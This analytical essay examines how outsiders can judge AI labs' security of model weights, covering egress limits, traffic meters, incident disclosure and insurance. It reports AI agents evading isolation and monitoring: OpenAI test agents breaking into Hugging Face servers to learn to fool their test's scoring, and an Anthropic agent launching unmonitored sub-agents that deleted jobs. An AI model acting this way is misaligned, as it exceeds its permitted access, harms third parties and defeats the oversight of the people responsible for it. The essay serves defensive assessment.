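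*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, May 2026) describes an attack that doesn't require opening the machine. It targets Milan, the first generation of AMD chips to support SEV-SNP. Starting with full control of the server's software, Shen and Qin loaded altered firmware and extracted the secret from which the chip derives its signing keys. They could then sign reports claiming any firmware version, including the latest. Part of the flaw is in start-up code that AMD can't change after manufacture.

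AMD answered that no action was necessary, because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. But readers still can't tell a genuine Milan attestation report from a forged one. Outsiders should ask which generation of chip signed a report, and give very little weight to reports from Milan chips.

### How fast could the weights leave?

Limits on outgoing data work even if a thief has compromised the software on the servers, as long as separate equipment enforces them. Anthropic lists such a limit among its controls but doesn't give a figure. With a figure, anyone could calculate how long a theft over the network would take by dividing the size of the model file by the limit.

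The table assumes that the weights take up 2 terabytes (2,000 gigabytes) and that the lab's monitoring has a 2 per cent chance each day of detecting a theft in progress. The 2 per cent figure is invented.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Chance of noticing in time | Time after compression to 0.5 terabytes | Chance of noticing in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 0.4% | 1.1 hours | 0.1% |
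| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 37% | 5.8 days | 11% |
| 10 gigabytes per day | 200 days | 98% | 50 days | 64% |

The first limit is far too loose to help. Under the last one, even mediocre monitoring has a good chance of detecting the theft. After 200 days the lab may also have replaced the model with a better one, although an old model can still be dangerous.

The right-hand columns matter because a thief doesn't need the file in its original form. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the file to a quarter of its size. In tests by Schnabl and colleagues, the compressed Llama model scored 51.4 per cent on general knowledge, against 58.9 per cent uncompressed, and they attributed some of the difference to other settings. Many thieves would accept that loss, so a lab should base its claim on the smallest version that still works well and say how small it thinks that is.

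A tight limit can also interfere with the lab's business. A token of text is about 4 bytes, so a limit of 10 gigabytes a day allows about 2.5 billion tokens, or 29,000 per second, before any formatting. A busy data centre may send much more than that. The lab could keep the full-size weights in a store with a very tight limit, but the machines that answer customers also need a copy, and their limit has to be looser.

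Outsiders should ask what the limit applies to. If it is 10 gigabytes a day for each staff account, a thief who controls 100 accounts can take the whole file in two days. If it applies to each site and the lab has 20 sites, a thief with access to all of them can take the file in ten days by copying a different part from each.

The lab also has to move weights itself. At 10 gigabytes a day, sending Model M to a new data centre would take more than six months, so there must be a faster route that the limit doesn't cover. It might be a special network line or an encrypted drive in a locked case. An auditor should look for that route first, because a thief would.

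### An outsider's own meter

An outsider who doubts the lab's figure could measure the traffic. Cankaya describes equipment for this in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. The equipment is meant for an agreement between rival states that don't trust each other's chips. A regulator and a lab could use a simpler version that only counts data.

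1. The two sides agree on a perimeter around the machines that hold weights, and trace every cable that crosses it.
2. They put a splitter on each optical fibre. A splitter can be as simple as two fused strands of glass that send some of the light down a second fibre, so both sides can inspect it under a microscope.
3. The outsider's meter counts the data on the second fibre. It doesn't have to read the traffic, so encryption makes no difference.
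4. Another splitter gives the lab a copy of everything the meter sends out. The lab can then check that its secrets aren't leaving through the meter.
5. From time to time, the outsider arranges for a dummy file of known size to leave without warning. This tests both the meter and the limit.

Much of the equipment already exists. Cankaya cites the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse, which used 60 devices to copy and time-stamp traffic on its Frankfurt network. Nobody has yet shown that a complete system would withstand a determined state, and Cankaya lists what an AI data centre's traffic consists of as an open question.

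A meter on outgoing data can sometimes rule out a theft over the lines it covers. If it has recorded every byte sent since the weights arrived, the total is 300 gigabytes, and no useful version of the model is smaller than 500 gigabytes, then no complete copy can have left over those lines. Few other kinds of evidence can show that a theft didn't happen. But at 10 gigabytes a day, the total reaches 500 gigabytes in 50 days, so this method works better for a storage site that sends out almost nothing than for a site that serves customers.

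At a busy site, a thief could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary traffic. If the site sends out a terabyte of answers a day, a thief who can replace 1 per cent of it can take 10 gigabytes a day while the total on the meter looks normal. In Cankaya's full design, the outsider's device records hashes of the traffic. The outsider later picks some answers at random, and isolated machines inside the building rerun the model to see whether it gives the same answers. If 1 per cent of answers contain stolen data, checking 300 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The lab would have to set up its model to give exactly the same answer twice, which takes special engineering.

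The meter also can't detect a drive that someone carries out of the building. Two terabytes fit on a drive the size of a matchbox, so a lab that claims a network limit should also explain how it searches people and tracks its disks. Cankaya would add continuous monitoring of who enters and which machines they touch, and sensors for radio and sound signals that could carry data out without using the cables.

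Copies of the weights at other sites are the largest gap for a lab that runs its models in several companies' data centres. Even if the lab limits outgoing data at its own building to 10 gigabytes a day, a thief could copy the same weights in 4.4 hours from a cloud host with an unrestricted gigabit line.

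## Incident records, staff who can speak, and money at stake

A real break-in tests things that an arranged attack or a network meter usually can't, such as whether the staff on duty take an alarm seriously. Two incidents in 2026 let outsiders see how frontier labs respond when someone gets in.

### How to read an account of a break-in

Every large company loses a password sometimes, so the first thing to check in an incident record is how far the intruder got. An intruder who took over one laptop and then got stuck is some evidence that the inner defences work, while one who became an administrator is evidence that they don't.

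The next thing to find out is who noticed the intruder. If the lab's own monitoring did, it might catch the next one too. The lab might never have known about an intruder that a customer or a journalist had to report.

An account should also include how long the intruder was inside before anyone noticed and how long the lab then took to shut the intruder out. Labs have more reason to advertise the response time, which is often much shorter. For weight theft, the time before discovery matters more because nobody can take back a stolen copy.

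It also matters whether outsiders can check a lab's account of an incident, and sometimes even the lab can't. According to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents outside the company's monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes this was a mistake but has no record that would confirm it. Staff found out only because the jobs were missing, and someone copying a file to steal it would not leave that kind of sign.

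### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to stay isolated from each other and from the internet, but they exchanged messages through a shared internal service and got online. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

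OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents also gained full administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that they accessed hundreds of stored secrets. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data, product functionality or availability. That statement doesn't mention model weights, so anyone worried about theft should ask whether the agents could have reached them.

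The dates in OpenAI's technical report reveal more about its defences than the depth of the intrusion does.

| Date | What OpenAI saw | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team noticed an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders handling the July outage still didn't know that the board existed |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert, which responders traced to the agents and their message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
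| 5 July | An alert after an outage, then evidence that someone had administrator control of the shared service | Took the service offline, fixed flaws, and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's public announcement of a break-in | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was safe |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Stopped the tests, and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

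The agents got back onto the internet on 8 July, 11 days before the alert that exposed them. If the imaginary lab limited outgoing data to 1 megabyte per second, a thief who went unnoticed for 11 days could steal the compressed version of Model M, because copying it out would take 5.8 days. If the limit were 10 gigabytes a day, copying it would take 50 days, and the thief would not finish in time.

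OpenAI deserves some allowance for the attackers it faced. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The agents started inside the company and found flaws nobody had known about, so a well-defended lab might have failed to stop them too. But this doesn't excuse the decision by the people on duty on 27 June to let the test continue after the alarm had worked. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise concludes that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings.

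OpenAI also points out that its test environment lacked the safeguards its products have. This defence is weaker, because a thief can choose the least protected environment, and a lab usually keeps its unreleased models in its research systems.

### What outsiders could check, and what came out later

Hugging Face is the best independent witness. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its models were responsible. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about stolen login details, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and found the name of an OpenAI server in its own records. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face's later report also includes code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's is almost all text.

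No outsider is in a similar position to check what happened within OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six unpaid days on OpenAI's premises. They read agents' unredacted records and found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the test's scoring system, rather than to steal answers, as was commonly believed. But their review did not cover the compromise of OpenAI's own systems or the company's response, and they didn't see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from passages they marked.

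They also had to rely heavily on an OpenAI model to analyse the records, and it was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings. CrowdStrike assisted OpenAI's lawyers, an arrangement companies often use to keep an expert's work confidential. An outsider should therefore be fairly confident about what happened at Hugging Face, but less confident about how far the agents got inside OpenAI.

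Ten days after its report, OpenAI admitted that it had kept quiet about another episode. Outside researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts by its agents on a disused German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI promised a framework for disclosing such behaviour.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 incidents, according to YAC News' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face AI agent attack* (2026). If so, OpenAI publicly reported only about a third of the cases. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

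These are allegations that OpenAI can contest in court. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the company's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has identified. Losing control of an agent is a different failure from losing the weights, but a lab that under-reports one kind of incident gives outsiders less reason to trust its silence about others.

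### The contractors' key

In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic that contractors had been using its models without permission. The contractors worked for companies that label data for Anthropic. They had used a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, a code that lets a program use the models. The key worked for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block help with biological weapons.

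Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day. That is a good response time, but Mythos Preview had been exposed for more than 200 times as long, and Anthropic needed a tip to find out. A lab that publicised only its response time would hide the more worrying number, the length of the exposure.

SiliconANGLE (2026) may have covered the same event in April, when Anthropic was investigating a report that members of a private online forum had accessed Mythos through a supplier.

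Anthropic says nobody took weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks. A key lets its holder query the model, much as a customer does, so the incident is weak evidence about whether someone could copy the weights. It is stronger evidence about Anthropic's control over suppliers, which also matters for preventing weight theft.

### Why candid labs look worse

METR had an AI agent search public documents for cases of AI agents misbehaving, and METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 24 cases from that search. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's own reports and three from an OpenAI blog post. The count depends mostly on how much each company publishes, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's.

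Suppose a careful lab has 10 security incidents a year and publishes 9, while a careless lab has 40 and publishes 4. A reader who counts announcements will prefer the careless lab. If customers punish labs for each announcement, the careful lab will also publish fewer incidents.

OpenAI has benefited before from keeping a breach quiet. In 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum where staff discussed their work. OpenAI told employees but not the public, and Metz (2024) revealed the breach more than a year later in the *New York Times* article *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too*.

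A lab may also report no incidents because it hasn't looked for them. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests, and it then reported three cases in which its models had already broken into real computer systems. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs, but in a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, complains that Anthropic still hasn't fully answered whether those three cases are the only ones.

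Mandatory reporting helps because a lab can no longer improve its image by keeping quiet about incidents. Three existing rules differ widely in how they treat a theft of model weights that has not yet hurt anyone.

| Rule | Must the lab report a quiet theft? | Deadline | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No, only a theft that leads to death or injury | 15 days | A state emergency office |
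| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if it is a serious breach | 5 days for a first report | The EU's AI Office |
| US securities rules adopted in 2023 | Yes, if it would matter to a reasonable investor | 4 business days after the company decides that it would | The public |

The securities rule covers only companies that must report to investors, which now include Anthropic. Anthropic's silence about thefts should therefore count as slightly stronger evidence than a private lab's, because concealing a serious theft would now probably break the law.

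A reporting rule can't cover incidents that the lab hasn't noticed. If the careless lab notices only 10 of its 40 incidents, it will report the same number as the careful lab without breaking the law. A regulator should also ask who discovered each incident, because a lab that keeps learning about break-ins from other people is probably missing some. METR also wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

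### Staff who can contradict the company

Some facts about a lab's security are known to hundreds of employees. If the lab lies about one of these facts, any of those employees could expose the lie, so if none of them contradicts the lab's claim, that is evidence the claim is true. The evidence is stronger if the employees are free to speak.

Suppose 200 people know that a lab's claim is false, and each has a 1 per cent chance of saying so publicly within a year. The chance that nobody does is about 13 per cent (0.99²⁰⁰). If nobody ever contradicts a true claim, a year of silence is about 7.5 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance of speaking to 0.1 per cent, the chance that nobody contradicts a false claim rises to 82 per cent, and this likelihood ratio falls to 1.2. These figures are invented and assume that employees decide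 independently.

This evidence is much weaker for facts that few people know. If only five people know the alarm settings, there is a 95 per cent chance that none of them would dispute a false claim about those settings, even if they were free to speak.

California law protects some of these employees. SB 53 forbids large developers from punishing staff who warn the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. It also requires an anonymous internal reporting channel. But it covers only employees whose work is assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who sees colleagues bypassing two-person approval may have to rely on an older state law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the authorities. Neither law clearly protects someone who goes to a newspaper.

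Federal law also protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, and Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company went public. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects in large cases.

A lab's contracts can deter staff from speaking. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped these terms after the news site Vox reported on them. Outsiders can ask any lab to publish its standard exit agreement, since doing so would not help anyone steal a model.

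In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers reject OpenAI's account and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak believed managers objected to how he had communicated with METR, and said that communicating with METR was part of his job.

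OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said in a podcast interview that a major reason was a memo he had written and shared with board members, which criticised how the company protected its weights from theft by foreign spies. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right, and a lab needs to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets. But staff silence becomes weaker evidence if remaining employees believe, rightly or wrongly, that speaking to an outside evaluator could get them fired. The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing exactly what its staff may tell evaluators without asking permission.

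### Promises that cost a weak lab more

A lab can also back its security claims by promising to pay compensation after a theft. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed that an action can reveal hidden quality if it is harder or more expensive for those who lack the quality. The promise meets this condition because a lab with weak security expects to pay more often.

Under the earlier assumptions, a strong lab has a 2 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in a year, and a weak lab has a 20 per cent chance. A quarter of thefts become public. Strong security costs $100 million a year, and customers would pay $150 million extra for it if they were sure of getting it. Each lab considers promising to pay a fixed sum if a theft becomes public.

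- The strong lab has a 0.5 per cent chance of paying (0.02 × 0.25). It can afford the promise if the expected payment is below $50 million, so the sum must be less than $10 billion.
- The weak lab has a 5 per cent chance of paying (0.20 × 0.25). It will avoid the promise if the expected payment is above $150 million, so the sum must be more than $3 billion.

Any sum between $3 billion and $10 billion would therefore distinguish the strong lab from the weak one. A promise of $100 million would not, because the weak lab would expect to pay only $5 million a year and would be willing to make it too.

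The scheme fails if weak labs are also bad at noticing thefts. In the earlier case, where the weak lab's poor monitoring made a clean record useless as evidence, both labs would be equally likely to pay, so customers would learn nothing from the promise. A lab could partly fix this by also promising to pay if an outside team finds an unlisted copy of its weights.

In 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. The expense alone doesn't show that Anthropic's security is now strong, because a lab with weak security would have even more reason to move engineers. Anthropic also reports that the wider effort reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and made its computing clusters block outgoing traffic by default. These changes are improvements if its account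 is accurate.

### Warranties and contracts

Security companies already sell small versions of such promises. In 2016 SentinelOne, a maker of computer security software, offered customers up to $1,000 for each machine that ransomware damaged despite its product, with a limit of $1 million per customer. Customers know when to claim because the attackers lock their machines and demand money, but nobody may ever notice that someone has copied a weight file.

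A large penalty in a customer's contract may also be unenforceable. American courts generally refuse to enforce a penalty far larger than the loss the parties could reasonably expect, and a customer may lose very little when someone steals the lab's weights. To make a multibillion-dollar promise believable, a lab would do better to place the money with an independent trustee. Contracts work better for narrow duties, such as telling the customer about a break-in within 48 hours.

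Government contracts carry stronger penalties. Under the False Claims Act, the US government can recover three times its losses from a contractor that lied to get paid, and an insider who reports the lie gets a share. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a case brought by Brian Markus, a former cybersecurity manager, who alleged that it had misrepresented its compliance with federal security rules. Markus received $2.61 million. A lab takes a larger risk when it certifies its security to a federal customer than when it makes the same claim on its website, because its own engineers can collect a share of the money recovered if they report a false certification.

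### Can insurers tell strong security from weak?

An insurer can see confidential details and loses money if it judges them badly, so its price could be good evidence of how secure the model is. Suppose an insurer charges $30 million a year to cover a $1 billion loss from weight theft, and keeps a third of that for costs and profit. It apparently expects to pay out $20 million a year on average, which implies a 2 per cent chance of a claim each year. If only a quarter of thefts are discovered, the implied chance of theft is about 8 per cent a year.

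Evidence is mixed on whether insurers can judge security this well. Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues studied more than 100 American policies in *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (2019). Many insurers charged a flat rate or set prices by the customer's size and industry, and only the more sophisticated insurers considered specific security controls. In their questionnaires, insurers also asked too little about suppliers, which for a lab include the cloud hosts.

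Insurers have learned more since then. In *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023), the broker Marsh McLennan compared clients' answers about their security with their insurance claims. Organisations that used automated tools to keep their systems on secure settings were about six times less likely to have an incident. Part of that difference may be because careful companies also do many other things well, but insurers can still use it to set prices.

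This experience doesn't transfer easily to model weights. Insurers have thousands of ransomware claims to learn from but hardly any thefts of frontier models. Standard policies also tend to exclude the value of stolen trade secrets, which would be most of the lab's loss. Since 2023 Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, has required its cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function. A quiet theft by spies might fall outside that exclusion, but the lab would have to argue that afterward.

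The cyber insurance market may also be too small. Munich Re, which insures other insurers, estimated worldwide cyber premiums at about $15 billion in 2024. A single $3 billion payout would use up a fifth of that.

A statement that a lab "has cyber insurance" is therefore almost no evidence that its weights are secure. A policy that explicitly covered weight theft, for a large sum and at a published price, would be much better evidence. The lab's answers to the insurer's questions are also some evidence, because the lab can lose its cover if an answer is false. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel an electronics company's policy because the company had wrongly stated that it used multi-factor login throughout. The two sides agreed to void the policy.

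### Misleading investors

Anthropic now risks far more money than before if it makes false claims about its security. In November 2026 it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). If the offering documents contained a materially false statement, buyers could recover their losses below that price without proving that Anthropic meant to deceive them. If the falsehood made the share price fall to $73, those losses would be up to $9.8 billion, close to the top of the range that separates strong labs from weak ones in the earlier example. Directors and the banks that sold the shares could also be liable unless they had investigated properly, so they have reason to question the company's security staff.

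Investors suing over statements made elsewhere, such as in a risk report, generally have to show that the company knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The leading security case involves SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian spies used to reach US government agencies. The SEC sued it in 2023, alleging that a security statement on its website described strong passwords and access controls that its staff knew were lacking. In 2024 a judge let the fraud claim about that statement proceed, but dismissed claims based on the company's press releases, blog posts and podcasts because what they said was too vague to mislead investors. The SEC dropped the case in 2025, before trial.

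Company lawyers could respond to this unhelpfully, by publishing less detail and more general warnings that a breach could happen. Now that shareholders can sue over Anthropic's risk reports, future ones may become vaguer, with more statements like "we take security extremely seriously", which probably can't lead to an expensive lawsuit. If the reports stay specific, they deserve more trust than its earlier ones, because a claim like "two people approve every request for the weights" can now lead to such a lawsuit if it is false.

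## Comparing one lab's security with another's

Even if two labs describe their security truthfully and in detail, a reader may not be able to tell which one is harder to steal from. In November 2026 Constantin summarised what several companies do about spies. OpenAI has turnstiles and "tented spaces" inside its offices. Anthropic says it vets staff strictly, controls their access and monitors for insider risk. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These measures probably all help, but they address different attacks, and nobody can rank the companies without knowing how many people and machines each measure covers.

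### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison of two labs is fair only if the same assessor examines both at about the same time, with the same attacker in mind and the same scope and depth of access.

If one team breaks into a lab in three weeks and another team gives up on a rival lab after twelve, the second team may just be less skilled. A lab that withstands a simulated attack by a criminal gang hasn't done better than a lab that lost to simulated spies. A lab that leaves its cloud hosts out of the test will look stronger than one that includes them.

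A lab can look less secure than another because it gave its assessor more access. Suppose two equally secure labs each have 30 serious flaws. An assessor with full access to the first lab finds 24, while an assessor working from outside the second finds 6. Judged by these counts, the first lab looks four times as bad.

The date of a security test matters because attackers' tools improve. In April 2026 Anthropic described Mythos, a model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and could write working attacks for as little as $50 a run, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). A lab that failed a test in May may therefore have faced attackers with much better tools than a lab that passed one in March.

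Labs' existing evidence usually fails to meet several of these conditions. For example, SOC 2 reports from two labs tend to differ in auditor, period and scope, and neither report has to specify what kind of attacker the lab is defending against.

### Why counting controls misleads

Suppose there are ten routes to a lab's weights. Lab A has blocked nine, and an attack through the tenth would cost $0.5 million. Lab B has blocked seven, and the cheapest of its three open routes would cost $2 million. A thief who is free to choose will take the cheapest route, so Lab B is four times as expensive to rob, even though counting blocked routes would rank Lab A first.

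| Attacker's budget | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000, a lone professional | Keeps its weights | Keeps its weights |
| $1 million, a criminal gang | Loses its weights | Keeps its weights |
| $10 million, a standard operation by a state agency | Loses its weights | Loses its weights |

Which of the two labs ranks higher matters only for attackers who can spend between $0.5 million and $2 million. Foreign spies can spend more than that, so a government worried about them should trust neither lab.

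Counting blocked routes also rewards the wrong repairs. "Blocked" here means very expensive to use, since no route is ever completely closed. If Lab B blocks the most expensive of its open routes, its count rises to eight, but a thief still needs only $2 million. Lab A could gain far more by blocking its one open route. If its next cheapest route costs $20 million, that repair would raise the cost of stealing its model from a quarter of Lab B's to ten times Lab B's.

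The count helps in judging the risk from thieves who can't choose their route. A dishonest supplier, for example, may have access to only one. If that route is equally likely to be any of the ten, and the supplier can afford the attack, the attack works 10 per cent of the time at Lab A and 30 per cent at Lab B. But gangs and intelligence agencies planning to steal something this valuable will look for the cheapest route.

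An assessor can only estimate these costs. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, Lab A's true cost might be as high as $1.5 million and Lab B's as low as $0.7 million, which would reverse their order. Because of this uncertainty, an assessor should sometimes report a tie.

### The December 2026 report on OpenAI and Anthropic

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level at which a lab should withstand criminal gangs and insiders. According to Faisal, this information came from two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not independently verify the report.

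Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, said on the record that the two were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", and that SL3 was itself "well below what you need" against a state like China. She thinks better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting what staff can reach (Mehta 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). These measures could slow the development of new models. Rosen also wants the US government to share classified threat assessments and expertise with the labs.

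Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, said the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". She sees a mismatch between what they say about risk and what they spend on security. Her opinion is about the labs' effort and adds little to the evidence about which security level they have reached.

Anthropic disputed how the newspaper had characterised the reviews. It said RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems.

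Retellings of the story differ in small ways that affect its meaning. Mehta's summary puts both labs "below" Level 3, while the article itself has "at or below". Faisal writes that Level 3 is enough to stop cybercriminals. That is reassuring only if the labs have fully reached it, and Rosen says they haven't. Georgakopoulos's *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026) and ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) make the weaker claim that both companies can cope with conventional or routine attacks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) points out that the level describes the labs, while the warning about hackers concerns their AI systems.

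All five articles retell the same newspaper report, so reading all five gives hardly more evidence than reading one. Rosen may also know the reviews that the two unnamed people described, in which case their statements aren't independent either.

Rating both companies "just below SL3" gives no reason to prefer one over the other. RAND's security levels are so far apart that stealing a model from one lab with that rating could cost much more than stealing one from another.

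### What an assessor can learn from outside

"At or just below SL3" means that a lab is no higher than SL3 but is close to it. Anthropic's objection weakens the flattering claim that the lab is close to SL3 much more than the claim that it is no higher.

An assessor can often show from outside that a lab falls short of a security level, because one serious gap is enough. Public documents, former employees and machines exposed to the internet can reveal such a gap. Anthropic's own risk reports are enough to show that it falls short of SL3, because they contain no promise about insiders with access to the systems that process weights, and RAND expects an SL3 lab to withstand such people. The reports therefore support Rosen's remark about Anthropic, regardless of what RAND was able to see.

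Showing that a lab is close to SL3 is much harder, because the assessor has to check that the measures work on every machine that holds weights. That takes access to the lab's records and systems. Without that access, RAND may have given Anthropic credit for controls that have large gaps. Anthropic's true level could be lower or higher than where RAND placed it.

The upper limit on OpenAI's level has to come from other evidence, such as the agents that took administrator control of one of its research clusters in July. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes another break-in, by a small Indian firm called Hacktron. According to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026), the attempt was part of a bug-hunting programme. Hacktron's team of three was much smaller than the team of ten professionals an SL3 lab should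 withstand, but the break-in lowers the estimate of OpenAI's level only if the route led towards the weights. It also doesn't show that Anthropic is harder to break into, because for a fair comparison the same three people would have to try equally hard there.

Outside assessors have tended to agree that AI labs are not secure against states. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covered an earlier report that judged neither data centres nor AI labs secure enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing weights. Outsiders are best able to support claims of this kind, that security falls short.

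### What Anthropic could show in reply

Anthropic says that a determined state could steal its models, so it can't rebut that claim, but it could try to show that it fully meets SL3. The most direct way would be to give RAND the access it lacked and let RAND publish the security level it finds.

An easier reply would be to name one measure that RAND wrongly marked as missing and have an auditor confirm that it exists. This would show that the review contained a mistake, but it wouldn't establish SL3. To establish SL3, someone with inside access would have to check the measures at every site, including the cloud hosts', and read the six caveats that Anthropic redacted in August. Testers would also have to stage a long attack by ten professionals and an attempted theft by an engineer with real access to the weights, since SL3 is supposed to prevent both. The engineer's attempt would be more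 informative, because Anthropic's promises don't cover theft by such people.

Impressive appointments wouldn't help outsiders much in comparing labs' security. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA, but a lab at SL2 could appoint the same people.

If Anthropic offers no such evidence, readers can eventually draw a conclusion from that too. Suppose 60 per cent of labs that fully met SL3 would let the assessor in within a year of a report like this, and 15 per cent of labs that didn't meet it would. If a year passes and the lab hasn't let the assessor in, the likelihood ratio is 40/85, or about 0.47. A reader who started at 50 per cent should then put the chance that the lab meets SL3 at about 32 per cent.

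### Security in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. For its Summer 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six domains, using evidence from before 3 June. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. These scores do not show that Anthropic's models are the hardest to steal.

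The Future of Life Institute says it "cannot assess critical practices such as cybersecurity investments to protect model weights", because companies rarely disclose them. It also can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

The panel saw some material about weight security, mostly in the domain for grading companies' published safety frameworks, but the entries are hard to compare.

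| Company | Grade for safety framework | What the evidence on mitigations tells a reader about theft |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | It will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections |
| OpenAI | C+ | It requires security controls once a model reaches its "High" threshold |
| Google DeepMind | C | It recommends a RAND level for each dangerous capability |
| Meta | C− | Little, since the measures listed mainly address misuse and loss of control |
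| xAI | D | Little, since the measures listed are safety training, system prompts and filters |

Google DeepMind has the most specific security targets in the table but the lowest grade of the top three. This is possible because the grade also covers how companies identify risks and who makes decisions. At least one reviewer credited the company for using RAND's levels. But DeepMind's framework refers to RAND's security goals and principles, not its lists of concrete measures, so an inspector couldn't check compliance by going through those lists.

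Weight protection also barely affects the overall score. It belongs to "containment", one of three areas within one of the four indicators in that domain. If reviewers weighted everything equally, which the Institute doesn't require, containment would count for 1/72 of the total. Raising a company from F to A+ on containment would then add about 0.06 to its score, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores differ by 0.38.

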